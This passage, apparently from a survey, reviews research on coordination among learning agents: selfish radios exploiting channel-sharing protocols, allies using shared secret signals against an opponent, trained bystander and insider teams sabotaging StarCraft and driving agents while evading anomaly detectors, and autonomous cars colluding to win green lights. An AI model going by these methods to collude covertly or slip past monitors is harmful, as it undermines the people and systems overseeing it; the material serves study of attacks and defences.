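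The chance of this start is ½ × 0.9² × 0.9² = 0.328, and Besson and Kaufmann counted 325 failures in 1,000 simulated runs. When they used a more refined bonus and three channels, 17 of 1,000 runs failed with two radios and 11 with three. Failures this rare are easy to miss in an average, so Besson and Kaufmann also plotted the results of individual runs.

The radios could stop colliding if two channels had the same score, because each radio would then break the tie at random. Boursier and Perchet proved that such a tie cannot occur if the channels have different numbers of successes and the radios calculate with perfect precision. A tie would make log t a solution of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, which is impossible when t is a whole number above 1. The proof does not strictly apply to real computers, because they round numbers, but no ties appeared in the simulations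 either. An occasional random choice after a series of collisions might also stop the collisions, but Besson and Kaufmann thought this method would be hard to tune and analyse.

A single learner does not have this problem. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes a test on a real network in Rennes, France, where one device used a similar score to choose among three frequencies. After 129 transmissions, its success rate was twice that of devices that chose at random.

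### Radios that want the best channel for themselves

A selfish radio, one designed only to get its own messages through, can easily exploit shared methods. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) lists several ways. In Musical Chairs, a selfish radio can rig the channel assignment to get the best channel. In DYN-MMAB, where the first radio to settle on a channel keeps it, a selfish radio can cut its exploration short and settle before the others, probably on the best channel. In SIC-MMAB, it can report false results to keep the others away from that channel. It can also alter other radios' messages by adding collisions, and nobody can tell which radio caused them.

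The radios can take turns on the M best channels, so that none benefits from competing for a particular position. Boursier and Perchet built such a method for radios that can measure a channel's quality even when they collide. A radio that deviates from it gains at most an amount that grows with log T, which is negligible per round in a long run. A radio that deviates to hurt the others also loses messages itself. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 for the two channels in use, a radio that makes its partner lose 100 messages loses at least 0.5/0.9 × 100, or about 56, apart from that small gain. If radios can also see collisions, they can communicate and threaten to punish everyone permanently once they detect cheating.

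If radios can detect only whether their own messages get through, no method with low regret can stop a selfish radio from keeping the best channel. Suppose the selfish radio occupies that channel and never leaves. The other radios get the same feedback as they would if the channel were dead and there were one fewer radio. Any method with low regret must abandon a dead channel, so the others leave and the selfish radio keeps it.

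In the example with two radios and success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, each radio averages 0.7 successful messages per round when they take turns. If one radio is selfish, it averages 0.9 and its partner 0.5. The group's total is still 1.4, so its regret hardly changes, and a designer who monitored only the total would not notice the selfish behavior.

To punish a cheat, a radio also has to stay on its channel. Some earlier methods protected against jammers, which block channels to cause harm, by having radios leave any channel under attack. A selfish radio could then pose as a jammer and have the best channel to itself.

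In *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (2025), selfish players do not know how many others have chosen the same option. Each estimates the number by calculating the Nash equilibrium implied by its current beliefs about the options.

### Radios that are mostly silent

Most of these methods assume that every radio transmits in every round. In Europe, devices on one common frequency band are allowed to transmit only 1 per cent of the time. Several of these devices can share a channel, so the aim is no longer to give every radio its own.

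If each radio is active with probability 0.1, a channel with one radio carries exactly one transmission in 10 per cent of rounds. With two radios this rises to 18 per cent, because both are active in only 1 per cent of rounds. It peaks at 38.7 per cent with nine or ten radios and falls with each additional radio.

Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet (2026) proved in *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* that when radios differ in how often they transmit, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows everything. A simple planner that places one radio after another where it helps most always achieves at least 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the best result. If it starts with the busiest radios, the guarantee rises to 61 per cent. If the radios choose for themselves, the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the best allocation, although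 the paper shows that the loss is limited under assumptions about the channels and the total traffic.

*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) lets players join and leave without a shared clock, so they cannot agree in advance that a collision in a particular round represents the bit 1.

### Channels that change

So far each channel has had a fixed quality. Suppose instead that, before the game starts, an adversary chooses the quality of every channel for every round. The radios see only their own rewards, and regret compares these rewards with those of the best fixed assignment of radios to channels. The adversary can block any message by setting rewards to zero for as long as it likes, and the receiver cannot tell this from a collision.

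In 2020, Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke found a method for two radios whose regret grows as T^(3/4), and conjectured that nothing could do better than T^(2/3). Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, disproved the conjecture with a method for any number of radios below K. Its regret is at most of order

M^(3/2) · √(KT) · [log(KMT)]²

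For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, though the other factors also matter.

In each message round of Gan's method, a public schedule specifies a yes-or-no question about the message, such as whether its first and third bits differ. The sender joins the receiver's channel if the answer is no and stays away if it is yes. The receiver can therefore infer a yes from a positive reward. It always ignores a zero reward and waits for another question. After enough positive rewards, it can work out the whole message.

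The adversary can delay this process but gains nothing by doing so. If g channels have positive rewards in a round, the group can lose at most g, and the message advances with probability at least g/(8MK). The group therefore loses at most about 8MK on average for each step the message advances, whatever the adversary does. If the adversary sets every channel's reward to zero, the message does not advance, but the group loses nothing because the best assignment also earns zero.

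Gan also keeps the number of messages low by having one radio do most of the exploring. That radio can change channel every round without notifying the others, which rarely move. The method is still far from practical. It needs a public table whose size grows as T^4.5, and with the constants in the proof, two radios on three channels would use a fixed assignment in any game shorter than about 22 million rounds.

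Gan's guarantee holds only if the adversary fixes the rewards in advance. If the adversary can react to the radios' earlier choices, every method without shared randomness has regret proportional to T in the worst case, even with two radios, three channels and visible collisions. Many controllers react to their users' earlier actions, so the guarantee would not cover a coalition that faces one. Such a coalition need not face the worst case, though, because an ordinary controller isn't designed to maximise the coalition's regret.

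## Two card players against a third

Two poker players who secretly agree to share their winnings can plan their tactics before the game, but they cannot talk about them at the table without giving themselves away. Game theorists model this as an adversarial team game, in which all team members receive the same payoff and the opponent loses whatever the team wins. The two defenders in bridge are in a similar position because the rules forbid private communication during play. Teammates in these games have no reason to compete with each other, so the games isolate the benefit of coordination.

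### A matching game

Suppose two allies and an opponent each pick left or right without seeing the others' choices. The allies win if they pick the same side and the opponent picks the other. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent game in which the allies win if they both pick the opponent's side.

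If the allies independently pick left with probabilities p and q, they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) when the opponent guesses left and pq when it guesses right. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller one cannot exceed 1/4. The allies reach 1/4 if each tosses a fair coin, but they then pick different sides half the time.

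If the allies toss a single coin before the game and both follow the result, they always match. The opponent knows nothing about the toss, so the allies win half the time. No plan can guarantee more, because an opponent that guesses at random is right at least half the time whenever the allies match.

The coin helps only because both allies know the result and the opponent does not; the result contains no information about the game. The allies can toss it a thousand times in advance and each keep a list of the results, then play a thousand rounds without exchanging a message. If the opponent gets the list, the allies win nothing, which is worse than if each had tossed their own coin.

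The advantage of a shared signal grows quickly with the size of the team. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) considers a game in which n players, including the opponent, each choose from m options. The allies win only if they all pick the opponent's option. They succeed with probability 1/m with a shared signal and 1/mⁿ⁻¹ without one, so the signal multiplies their expected winnings by mⁿ⁻². With ten allies and two options, it raises their chance from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2. Basilico and colleagues proved that mⁿ⁻² is the largest possible factor for any game in which everyone moves once, if the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

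### With and without a coordination device

A team-maxmin equilibrium gives the team the highest payoff that it can guarantee when its members randomise separately. For two allies with strategies x₁ and x₂ and an opponent with strategy y, the guaranteed payoff is

max_{x₁, x₂} min_y U(x₁, x₂, y)

where U is the team's expected payoff. In the matching game this is 1/4. A team-maxmin equilibrium is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team, but other Nash equilibria can be far worse. Suppose the allies win whenever both pick left, whatever the opponent does. Both picking right is then also a Nash equilibrium, because neither ally can win by switching alone. Allies that learn separately can get stuck there.

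With a coordination device, the team can instead draw a joint plan before each game. A plan specifies what a player does in every situation it might face, and a joint plan contains one plan for each ally. If μ is a probability distribution over joint plans, the guaranteed payoff becomes

max_μ min_y U(μ, y)

The solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device, or TMECor. In the matching game, μ assigns probability 1/2 to "both left" and 1/2 to "both right", and the payoff is 1/2.

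Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, also consider allies who can talk throughout the game. Suppose one ally sees which of m options the opponent has picked, and another must pick the same one to win. The allies always win if they can talk during the game, but win only one time in m if they can only plan beforehand.

Such losses were much smaller in randomly generated games. In three-player games with 2,048 possible endings, talking during play could in theory multiply the payoff by more than 45, but on average it multiplied it by less than 2. Payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so even a badly coordinated team usually earned something. Coordination matters much more in games that reward only a perfect match.

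### Passing a secret in public

Card players often want to tell a partner something about their hand through a bid or bet that the opponent can also see. The opponent will try to use that information against them, whereas the radios could signal by colliding because nobody was trying to exploit their messages.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One ally sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and announces a bit in public. The partner and the opponent then each guess the original bit. The team wins only if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong.

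Without a shared signal, any announcement that helps the partner also helps the opponent, and the team can guarantee a win only a quarter of the time. With a shared signal, the allies toss a coin beforehand, and one of them announces the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The partner knows the toss and always recovers the bit, while the opponent learns nothing and is wrong half the time, so the team wins half its games. The coin works like a cipher key, and the allies need a fresh toss for each game.

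### Why separate policies fall short

In ordinary MARL, each agent draws its action from its own policy, independently of the others. In the matching game, the allies would need to pick "both left" and "both right" half the time each. If each ally sometimes picks left and sometimes right, and nothing links their draws, they will sometimes mismatch.

Training the policies together does not remove this problem. Allies trained with a central critic can learn that matching is rewarded, but the critic can't coordinate their choices once they act separately. The best they can do with a critic alone is to settle on one side, which an adaptive opponent will soon guess.

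Carminati and colleagues describe the team as a single player that knows one ally's cards when acting for that ally but forgets them when acting for the partner. By Kuhn's theorem, a player that forgets nothing can do equally well by choosing a complete plan at random before the game or by choosing each action at random when its turn comes. A forgetful player can do better with a complete plan, because it cannot remember how its earlier random choices turned out.

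### Learning what a signal means

Celli and colleagues solve this problem by giving both policies an extra input. Before each game, their method, Soft Team Actor-Critic (STAC), draws one of a fixed number of signals at random and shows it to both allies. The signals mean nothing at first, but during training the allies learn to associate each one with a joint way of playing. The allies share the part of the network that interprets the signal, which Celli and colleagues found essential for them to give it the same meaning.

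They tested this on the matching game with a prize of 100, where the allies' best guaranteed payoff is 50 with a signal and 25 without. Neural fictitious self-play, in which each player learns to respond to the others' average behaviour, reached about 25 even when the allies shared their rewards. A version of STAC without signals cycled between "both left" and "both right", and the opponent exploited each pattern. With two signals, STAC came close to 50.

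The number of signals matters when a win is worth more on one side than the other. Suppose a win is worth 100 on the right and 50 on the left. The allies should pick right one third of the time, which guarantees an average of 33.3 whichever side the opponent guesses. Two equally likely signals cannot produce this split, but three can. STAC learned to send both allies left on two of the signals and right on the third.

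The signal also helped in three-player Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds and one public card, but less. The allies can see each other's bets in this game, which was usually enough for them to coordinate.

Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, add a way to collect joint experience. During training, the allies play a relaxed game in which they share their private information, so they can act as one player. The method stores their observations and actions, then deletes whatever an ally would not see in the real game. It then trains a set of signals, their probabilities and a policy for each ally to reproduce the recorded joint actions. If the records contain only "both left" and "both right", policies with signals can reproduce those pairs, while separate policies without signals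 would copy the frequency of each action but produce mismatches.

On matching games with prizes of 100 and 50, this method came close to the best guaranteed payoff, but three standard MARL methods did not. One of the three also used shared signals, so a signal alone was not enough. Results became unstable when Cacciamani and colleagues collected the allies' experience with QMIX, a method that combines the agents' value estimates, instead of fictitious self-play.

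In another test, two guards both had to reach whichever of four sites an attacker chose. The guards learned to link each signal to one site. If they cover the sites equally often, they succeed one time in four, compared with one in 16 if each picks a site independently.

Cacciamani and colleagues proved that the joint experience leads to an optimal plan if the allies have no private information except their own actions. Poker does not meet this condition. An ally that sees its partner's strong hand in training may learn to fold, but it cannot see that hand in the real game, so it does not know when to fold.

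### A handful of plans

Exact methods avoid listing every joint plan, because there are far too many. If an ally can hold any of 12 cards and must choose between two actions, it has 2¹² = 4,096 plans for that single decision. Two such allies have about 16.8 million joint plans.

Celli and Gatti proved that the team never needs to mix more plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. Their algorithm adds plans one at a time. In the matching game, it might start with "both left". The opponent's best reply is to guess left, and the team's best reply to that is "both right". Once the algorithm adds this plan, the best mixture uses each plan half the time. No other plan improves on this mixture, so the algorithm stops.

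Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, allow one ally to randomise within each joint plan while the other follows fixed instructions. They then measured how much a team of two could guarantee with only one, two or three such plans. These are the results when the opponent acts last:

| Game | One plan | Two plans | Three plans | Best possible |
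|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 12 card ranks | −0.0227 | −0.0153 | −0.0141 | −0.0140 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 0.2389 | 0.2534 | – | 0.2534 |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 0.2716 | 0.2840 | – | 0.2840 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.1840 | 0.2448 | 0.2815 | 0.2926 |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.2449 | 0.7037 | 0.7975 | 0.8359 |

In Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes, and liar's dice, where they bid on hidden dice, two plans are enough for the best payoff. In the second Leduc game, one plan secures only 29 per cent of the best payoff and three secure 95 per cent. This gap may overstate the value of a shared signal, because both allies could still randomise without one, whereas only one of them can in the one-plan column.

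In Kuhn poker, a minimal game with one card per player, the two colluding players still lose slightly to an opponent that acts last and plays perfectly. They win 0.0664 per game if the opponent acts first.

The algorithm of Farina and colleagues solved this Goofspiel game in 1.3 seconds, compared with almost 30 minutes for Celli and Gatti's. It solved the second Leduc game in 11 minutes, while the older algorithm did not finish in six hours. But this Leduc game has only 3,786 possible endings. After six hours, the newer algorithm had still not solved liar's dice with four faces, which has 262,080 endings, far fewer than bridge.

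### How hard the planning is

How hard it is to compute the allies' best strategy depends on whether they can communicate during the game. If they can talk throughout, a computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Celli and Gatti show that the problem is NP-hard, even for two allies, when they can only plan beforehand.

Carminati and colleagues convert the team game into an ordinary two-player game. A coordinator, who knows only what both allies know, tells each of them what to do for every hand it might hold. The representation of the team's strategies has a size of at most order

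|H| · (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

where |H| is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of actions available at any point, and k measures how much the allies' information differs. With two actions, each increase of one in k triples this bound. The method is therefore fast when the allies know nearly the same things.

*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) reports a different conversion that solved small Kuhn and Leduc games 183 to 694 times as fast as an earlier one. But unless P = NP, no efficient conversion can turn every team game into an equivalent two-player game that is easy to solve.

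A shared signal can raise a team's payoff and also make its best plan easier to compute. In games with a single simultaneous move, a team with a signal can find its best plan by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Without a signal, finding the best plan is NP-hard, and even closely approximating the payoff it guarantees is hard.

Allies without a signal can find some Nash equilibrium more easily than the best one. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that improves the team's strategies in small steps. Its running time for finding an approximate equilibrium grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, but the equilibrium it finds may be a bad one.

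The problem is even harder if the opponent is also a team that cannot talk. Carminati and colleagues proved that finding the best guaranteed strategy without shared signals is then complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. A solver has to find a plan that works against every reply, and checking the replies is already a hard problem.

### Allies who keep their own winnings

All these results assume that the allies split their winnings. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2025) uses the game of Chicken described earlier to show what can go wrong if they do not. A planner who looks only at the drivers' total payoff tells both to turn away, but each is then tempted to stay on course, and if both do, they get nothing.

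Zhang proposes that the team use only correlated equilibria, given the opponent's strategy. In Chicken, the best of these has both drivers turn away half the time and each driver stay on course alone a quarter of the time. Each earns 5.25 on average, slightly more than the 5 from the device described earlier. A driver told to turn away knows that the other will turn away with probability 2/3. Obeying earns ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.67, and staying on course earns ⅔ × 7 = 4.67, so the driver has no reason to disobey.

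In Zhang's examples, ignoring the allies' separate interests can cause an arbitrarily large loss. That result assumes all tempted allies deviate at the same time. If only one driver deviates, the total falls from 12 to 9 instead of to zero. Finding the best plan that selfish allies will follow is NP-hard in general, although Zhang identifies a class of games in which linear programming can find it efficiently.

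### An opponent that does not adapt

A team-maxmin strategy guarantees the allies a minimum payoff even if the opponent knows the strategy and chooses the best reply, so they can use it without learning how the opponent plays. But against an opponent that follows a fixed rule, it may give them a much lower payoff than a strategy suited to that rule.

Suppose the opponent in the matching game guesses left 70 per cent of the time and never changes. The allies can then win 70 per cent of their games without a shared coin if both always pick right. In every team game, allies can do without a shared coin against a fixed opponent, because a mixture of joint plans earns the average of what those plans earn, and the best single plan earns at least that much.

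The best fixed rule gives the allies more than they could otherwise guarantee without a signal. If the opponent guesses each side half the time and does not adapt, the allies win half their games by always picking left. A signal protects them only from an opponent that might notice they always pick left.

Against a fixed controller, the coalition therefore benefits less from shared randomness and more from knowing the hidden policy. But that knowledge may not be enough to find the best joint plan. Celli and Gatti proved that finding or approximating this plan is NP-hard even when the allies know the opponent's strategy exactly. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 26 per cent of the best payoff in games with up to 30 moves.

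A controller that its operator occasionally retrains falls between these extremes. The coalition can repeat one plan until the controller changes, but its members must then switch together, which requires a common signal or a way to communicate. Most controllers are also not true opponents. A traffic light is designed to keep traffic moving, and making a colluder wait does not in itself serve that goal, so a strategy designed for the worst case may be needlessly cautious.

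## Teams trained to make other trained agents fail

The allies in the card games played to win something from their opponent. A coalition can also have the sole goal of making other agents fail, in which case its members have no prize to divide. Peng and colleagues trained such a coalition. Its members could not see the policies, rewards or observations of the agents they were trying to defeat, and each observed only part of the environment.

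### Bystanders in someone else's battle

Most of the experiments use small battles from the strategy video game StarCraft II, which researchers often use to train agents. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. The victims are a trained team that fights an army run by the game's program. The attackers are bystanders, extra units that belong to neither army and do not harm the victims directly. They can influence the battle only through the space they share with the victims, such as by getting in the way. In the driving simulations, the bystanders are other cars on the same road.

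The victims in the StarCraft battles had trained with bystanders that moved at random, so bystanders that move with a purpose can create situations the victims never learned to handle. The simulated robot that beat a runner without standing up may have won for the same reason.

### One result at the end of each episode

The attackers find out whether the victims succeeded only when an episode ends, so three bystanders in a 60-step battle make 180 decisions and have a single result to learn from. Earlier attacks used the negative of the victims' reward, which a bystander cannot observe. Peng and colleagues also argue that a team of attackers learns little from this reward at first, because well-trained victims keep winning and nearly all the feedback is negative.

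Their alternative starts from what failure looks like from outside. Victims can fail because they take damage or run out of time, and a driver can also fail by breaking the traffic rules. The designer gives each of these signs a weight by hand and adds them up:

r = w₁ · damage + w₂ · delay + …

Calculating this at every step requires the full state, since a bystander cannot see a unit take damage on the far side of the map. Peng and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the reward at each step from what the bystanders do see. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier steps. If m_t is its estimate at step t and R is the final score of the episode, training minimises

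( R − Σ_t m_t )²

R is zero if the victims complete their task and a large positive number if they do not. The network's rewards for individual steps only have to add up to R, and its training data doesn't include a correct reward for any single step.

Many episodes together can determine how to split the total, though a single episode cannot. Suppose the bystanders see only blocked victims and free ones. In one episode they see three blocked steps and two free ones, the victims fail, and R is 10. In another they see five free steps, the victims succeed, and R is 0. The only split that fits both episodes gives 0 to a free step and 3.33 to a blocked one. With this split, the bystanders earn a reward each time they block a victim. The estimate can also mislead them, because it rewards whatever tends to accompany failure, even if it doesn't cause the failure.

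The technique, which *STAS* (2023) calls return decomposition, is older than this attack. *Latent Reward* (2024) describes a series of such methods that build on RUDDER (2019). In simulated robot tasks, *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that PPO learned very poorly from an episode's total reward alone, and that a learned split of that reward did better in every environment tested.

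### From a team value to separate decisions

The estimated reward belongs to the whole team, but each bystander has to choose its own action. Peng and colleagues handle this with a method that Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *QMIX*. Each agent has a network that gives a value Q_i to each of its own actions, based on what that agent has seen. A mixing network combines these into a value for the team:

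Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Q_n)

Training adjusts all the networks together, with the same kind of update as Q-learning, so that Q_tot predicts the team's return. The weights in the mixing network cannot be negative, so Q_tot never falls when one of the individual values rises. The team therefore gets the highest Q_tot when each agent picks its highest-valued action. Three agents with ten actions each need to compare only 30 individual values, instead of the values of 1,000 joint actions. The agents do not need the mixing network after training.

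The original method's mixing weights depend on the full state, which is available in a laboratory, but Peng and colleagues' formula mixes only the individual values.

Because of the restriction on its weights, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. The two colluders who do well if exactly one of them inflates its report have such a task, since each should inflate only when the other does not. QMIX has to rank one of a colluder's two actions at least as high as the other whatever its partner does.

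In sabotage, an agent's best action often doesn't depend on what its teammates do, so QMIX suits sabotage better than it suits sharing out a green light. If two bystanders can each block one exit, and every blocked exit delays the victims, each should block its exit whatever the other does. The same holds if the victims fail only when both exits are blocked, because blocking one never helps them. QMIX can still approximate the harder cases, and *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) investigates a version without the monotonicity restriction.

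### How often the victims failed

| Scene | Victims | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1m | One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, 1c_vs_30zg | One large machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, 8m | Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, MMM | Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | Three cars | 100% | 12% |
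| Intersection | One car | 72% | 28% |

The win rate fell by 96, 90, 87 and 96 percentage points on the four StarCraft maps. For the two driving scenes, the paper's introduction reports cuts of 80 and 40 per cent, but its results table gives 88 and 44 percentage points.

The new reward mattered most where the victims' task was fairly easy. It reduced the win rate by about 80 points on the 8m map, compared with 20 for the older reward, and by 90 points on the highway, compared with 25. On a difficult map where six units face eight, both rewards reduced it by about 90 points. Victims that barely manage their task may be so easy to disturb that the choice of reward hardly matters.

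On 8m and the highway, the estimated reward beat even the version that calculates damage and delay from the full state. This may be because the hand-set weights reward damage that does not lead to defeat, while the network's estimates have to add up to the actual result.

With two bystanders on the 8m map, training took 2 million episodes, down from 18 million with the older reward. Either amount is practical only in a simulator, because at one minute per episode, 2 million episodes would take almost four years without a break and 18 million would take 34.

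Peng and colleagues compared different rewards but did not test a rule that required no learning, such as always driving slowly in front of the victim. This is a serious gap because the greedy rule succeeded against traffic lights. At the intersection, three attackers faced a single car, so simply blocking it might have caused much of the damage.

### Whether existing defences work

Peng and colleagues conclude that existing techniques cannot defend against their attack. Their own results are more mixed:

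| Defence | Scene | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1m | 100% | 4% |
| CAMP | 1m | 100% | 6% |
| PATROL | 1m | 98% | 82% |
| PATROL, after the attackers retrained | 1m | 98% | 38% |
| None | Intersection | 72% | 28% |
| CAMP | Intersection | 82% | 44% |

CAMP, which makes a policy less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, had almost no effect on the StarCraft map. PATROL, which treats defence as a game between victim and attacker, worked well until the attackers retrained, and even then the victim won 38 per cent of its battles instead of 4. Peng and colleagues object that PATROL assumes two players with opposed interests and a defender who knows the attacker in advance. The objection is fair for an open road, but it only shows that the defence has limits.

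They also retrained the victims against three fixed attackers. The victims' win rate under attack rose from 0 to 80 per cent, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95 to 35 per cent. They had apparently adapted so closely to these attackers that they fought worse without them. The paper does not report training on a mixture of attacked and ordinary battles, which would be an obvious next step.

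Peng and colleagues also did not try a defence designed for coordinated attacks. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) train teams against an attack that targets one member and then the members that assist it.

However, training against varied attackers does not always help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, attacked ordinary teams and teams trained this way. Under attack, both kinds of team lost every battle on the 8m map. On a map with 27 soldiers against 30, the ordinary team's win rate fell from 94 to 28 per cent, and that of the team trained against attackers fell from 84 to 29 per cent. These attackers could change what a victim saw, which gave them more power than a bystander has.

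### Attackers inside the team

Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CAMA*, studied attackers that belong to the victims' own team. Two to four members of a StarCraft team turn against it, while the rest follow a frozen policy. The study compares three ways to organise the attackers:

- **Collective:** The attackers pool their observations and attack at every step.
- **Disguised:** They pool their observations but attack only when the predicted benefit, averaged over the group, passes a threshold. Otherwise they act as loyal members would.
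- **Spied:** Each attacker applies the threshold to its own predicted benefit. Those below it act loyally and pass on what they see.

The comparison also includes five earlier methods, with several attackers, each acting on its own observations. The results below come from a map where two mixed armies meet. The damage score is the attackers' reward. Alarms are the number of times per step a detector flags an attacker for unusual behaviour. This number can exceed one because there are several attackers.

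| Organisation | Damage score with 2, 3 and 4 attackers | Alarms per step with 2, 3 and 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated (a method called AMI) | 16.39, 18.28, 17.64 | 1.57, 2.11, 2.45 |
| Collective | 17.31, 18.70, 19.41 | 1.58, 2.13, 2.17 |
| Disguised | 17.11, 18.51, 18.93 | 1.38, 1.62, 1.92 |
| Spied | 16.96, 18.29, 18.57 | 1.29, 1.41, 1.45 |

Collective attackers did the most damage in all 12 combinations of map and group size. They beat the best uncoordinated method by 2.3 to 6.4 per cent on this map, but by at most about 3 per cent on the two simpler maps, 8m and MMM. Pooling observations therefore helps, but attackers can do most of the damage without it.

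The other two modes do less damage than the collective mode but are harder to detect. Both set off fewer alarms in every setting, and battles lasted longer. On the MMM map with two attackers, battles lasted an average of 55 steps under the collective attack, 75 under the disguised one and 127 under the spied one. Timing also mattered, since attackers that struck equally often but at random moments did less damage.

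Niu and colleagues prove that each mode is at least as good as the one before it, by a measure that rewards damage and concealment and subtracts costs. The proof assumes that attackers can recognise when an attack is not worthwhile, so skipping those attacks raises the score almost by definition. The experiments do not always show this advantage. With four attackers on the MMM map, the spied mode scored 18.62 with 2.07 alarms per step, while one uncoordinated method scored 18.80 with 1.72.

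Insiders also cause damage by not doing their job. Peng and colleagues found that making one member of a team act at random could sharply raise the team's failure rate. Part of the damage from each additional insider may therefore come from the loss of a loyal member. Adding a bystander doesn't remove a loyal member, so bystanders are a cleaner test of what attackers achieve through their own actions.

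### What the attackers need to know

The bystanders learn only which actions earn reward, without modeling the victims, and they need millions of episodes. Chen and colleagues instead record the victims' observations and actions and train surrogate models on them. At each step, a learned policy picks one victim and a harmful action, and the attack uses the surrogate to find how to change that victim's input to provoke the action.

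On the 8m map, this targeted attack reduced the victims' win rate from 100 per cent to zero. As at the Cologne junction, a cruder attack could do about as much damage. Random changes to every victim's input reduced the win rate to 6 per cent on 8m, and did slightly more harm than the targeted attack on the map with 27 soldiers. The targeted attack was much better hidden, however. On 8m, its changes were about a third as large as the random ones, and a detector scored 0.59 against it and 0.86 against the random changes, where 1 is perfect.

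*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies attackers who cannot see the victims' actions and so cannot use an ordinary surrogate. The attack learns to predict each team member's observation from the others' observations, then changes the observations slightly to make these predictions fail. Members may then disagree about, say, which enemy is weakest. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations could be enough. In five of six StarCraft battles, this attack did more harm than a surrogate-based one at many of the limits set on the size of the changes.

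Andam and colleagues also tested an attack that reads no data and pushes each member's input in a direction at right angles to the others. It often matched the surrogate-based attack in simulated foraging and warehouse tasks, but in three of the six StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise. Both attacks can alter the victims' inputs directly, whereas a bystander has to cause the same confusion by moving around, so these results do not show that a bystander could learn equally fast.

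### Damage and private gain

All the attackers achieve their goal when the victims lose a battle, and one attacker's success does not reduce another's, so adding members to the team should help. Peng and colleagues found that it did on each of the three maps where they tried one to three bystanders. In the experiments of Niu and colleagues, adding an attacker raised the damage score in 63 of 64 comparisons. The exception was AMI in the table above, whose score fell from 18.28 to 17.64 with a fourth attacker. Niu and colleagues suggest that uncoordinated attackers interfered with each other, although the results with four attackers also varied considerably between runs.

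The vehicles that misreported themselves to traffic lights each gained less as their coalition grew. The sabotage studies measured total damage rather than gain per member, but damage per member also falls as attackers are added. On the MMM map, the collective attackers' score per member dropped from 7.8 with two attackers to 4.8 with four. The attackers were not competing for anything, but each new one could add less damage because a team can lose a battle only once.

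A better test of rivalry is whether a member would be better off if another left. In the example with two crossing roads, the colluder on the first road would get a green light if the two on the second road left. A saboteur rarely gains when a partner leaves, unless the partner is clumsy or attracts attention. Alarms generally increased with the number of attackers, so the risk of detection may limit the size of a group of saboteurs more than competition does.

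Attackers can also use sabotage for private gain. Peng and colleagues imagine an attacker that makes one brand's self-driving cars crash to help a competitor. A single company that controls all the attacking cars would keep whatever business it wins, but several companies attacking together would still have to compete for the customers.

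## Self-driving cars that choose routes together

Many traffic lights lengthen the green for a road when more cars use it, so a group of cars can gain green time by moving to that road together. The cars are real and send no false reports, so neither certificates nor checks for invented vehicles would stop them. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, found such a coalition among 15 simulated cars.

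### Three cars and a longer green

The cars make the same trip every day, each at its own fixed time. Ten are autonomous and can communicate, and humans drive the other five. Route 0 is shorter than Route 1, and the two routes meet at a traffic light. In each 50-second cycle, Route 0 gets 21 seconds of green and Route 1 gets 19 by default, with ten seconds left for the changeovers. If at least two cars used Route 1 the day before, Route 1 gets 31 seconds and Route 0 gets nine.

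At first every car takes Route 0, which gives the lowest total travel time. A car that switches to Route 1 alone gains nothing, because it has a longer drive and doesn't get a longer green light. Cars 1 and 5 can gain by switching together, because two cars are enough to trigger the longer green light. Car 6 then gains by following them. The travel times below are in seconds.

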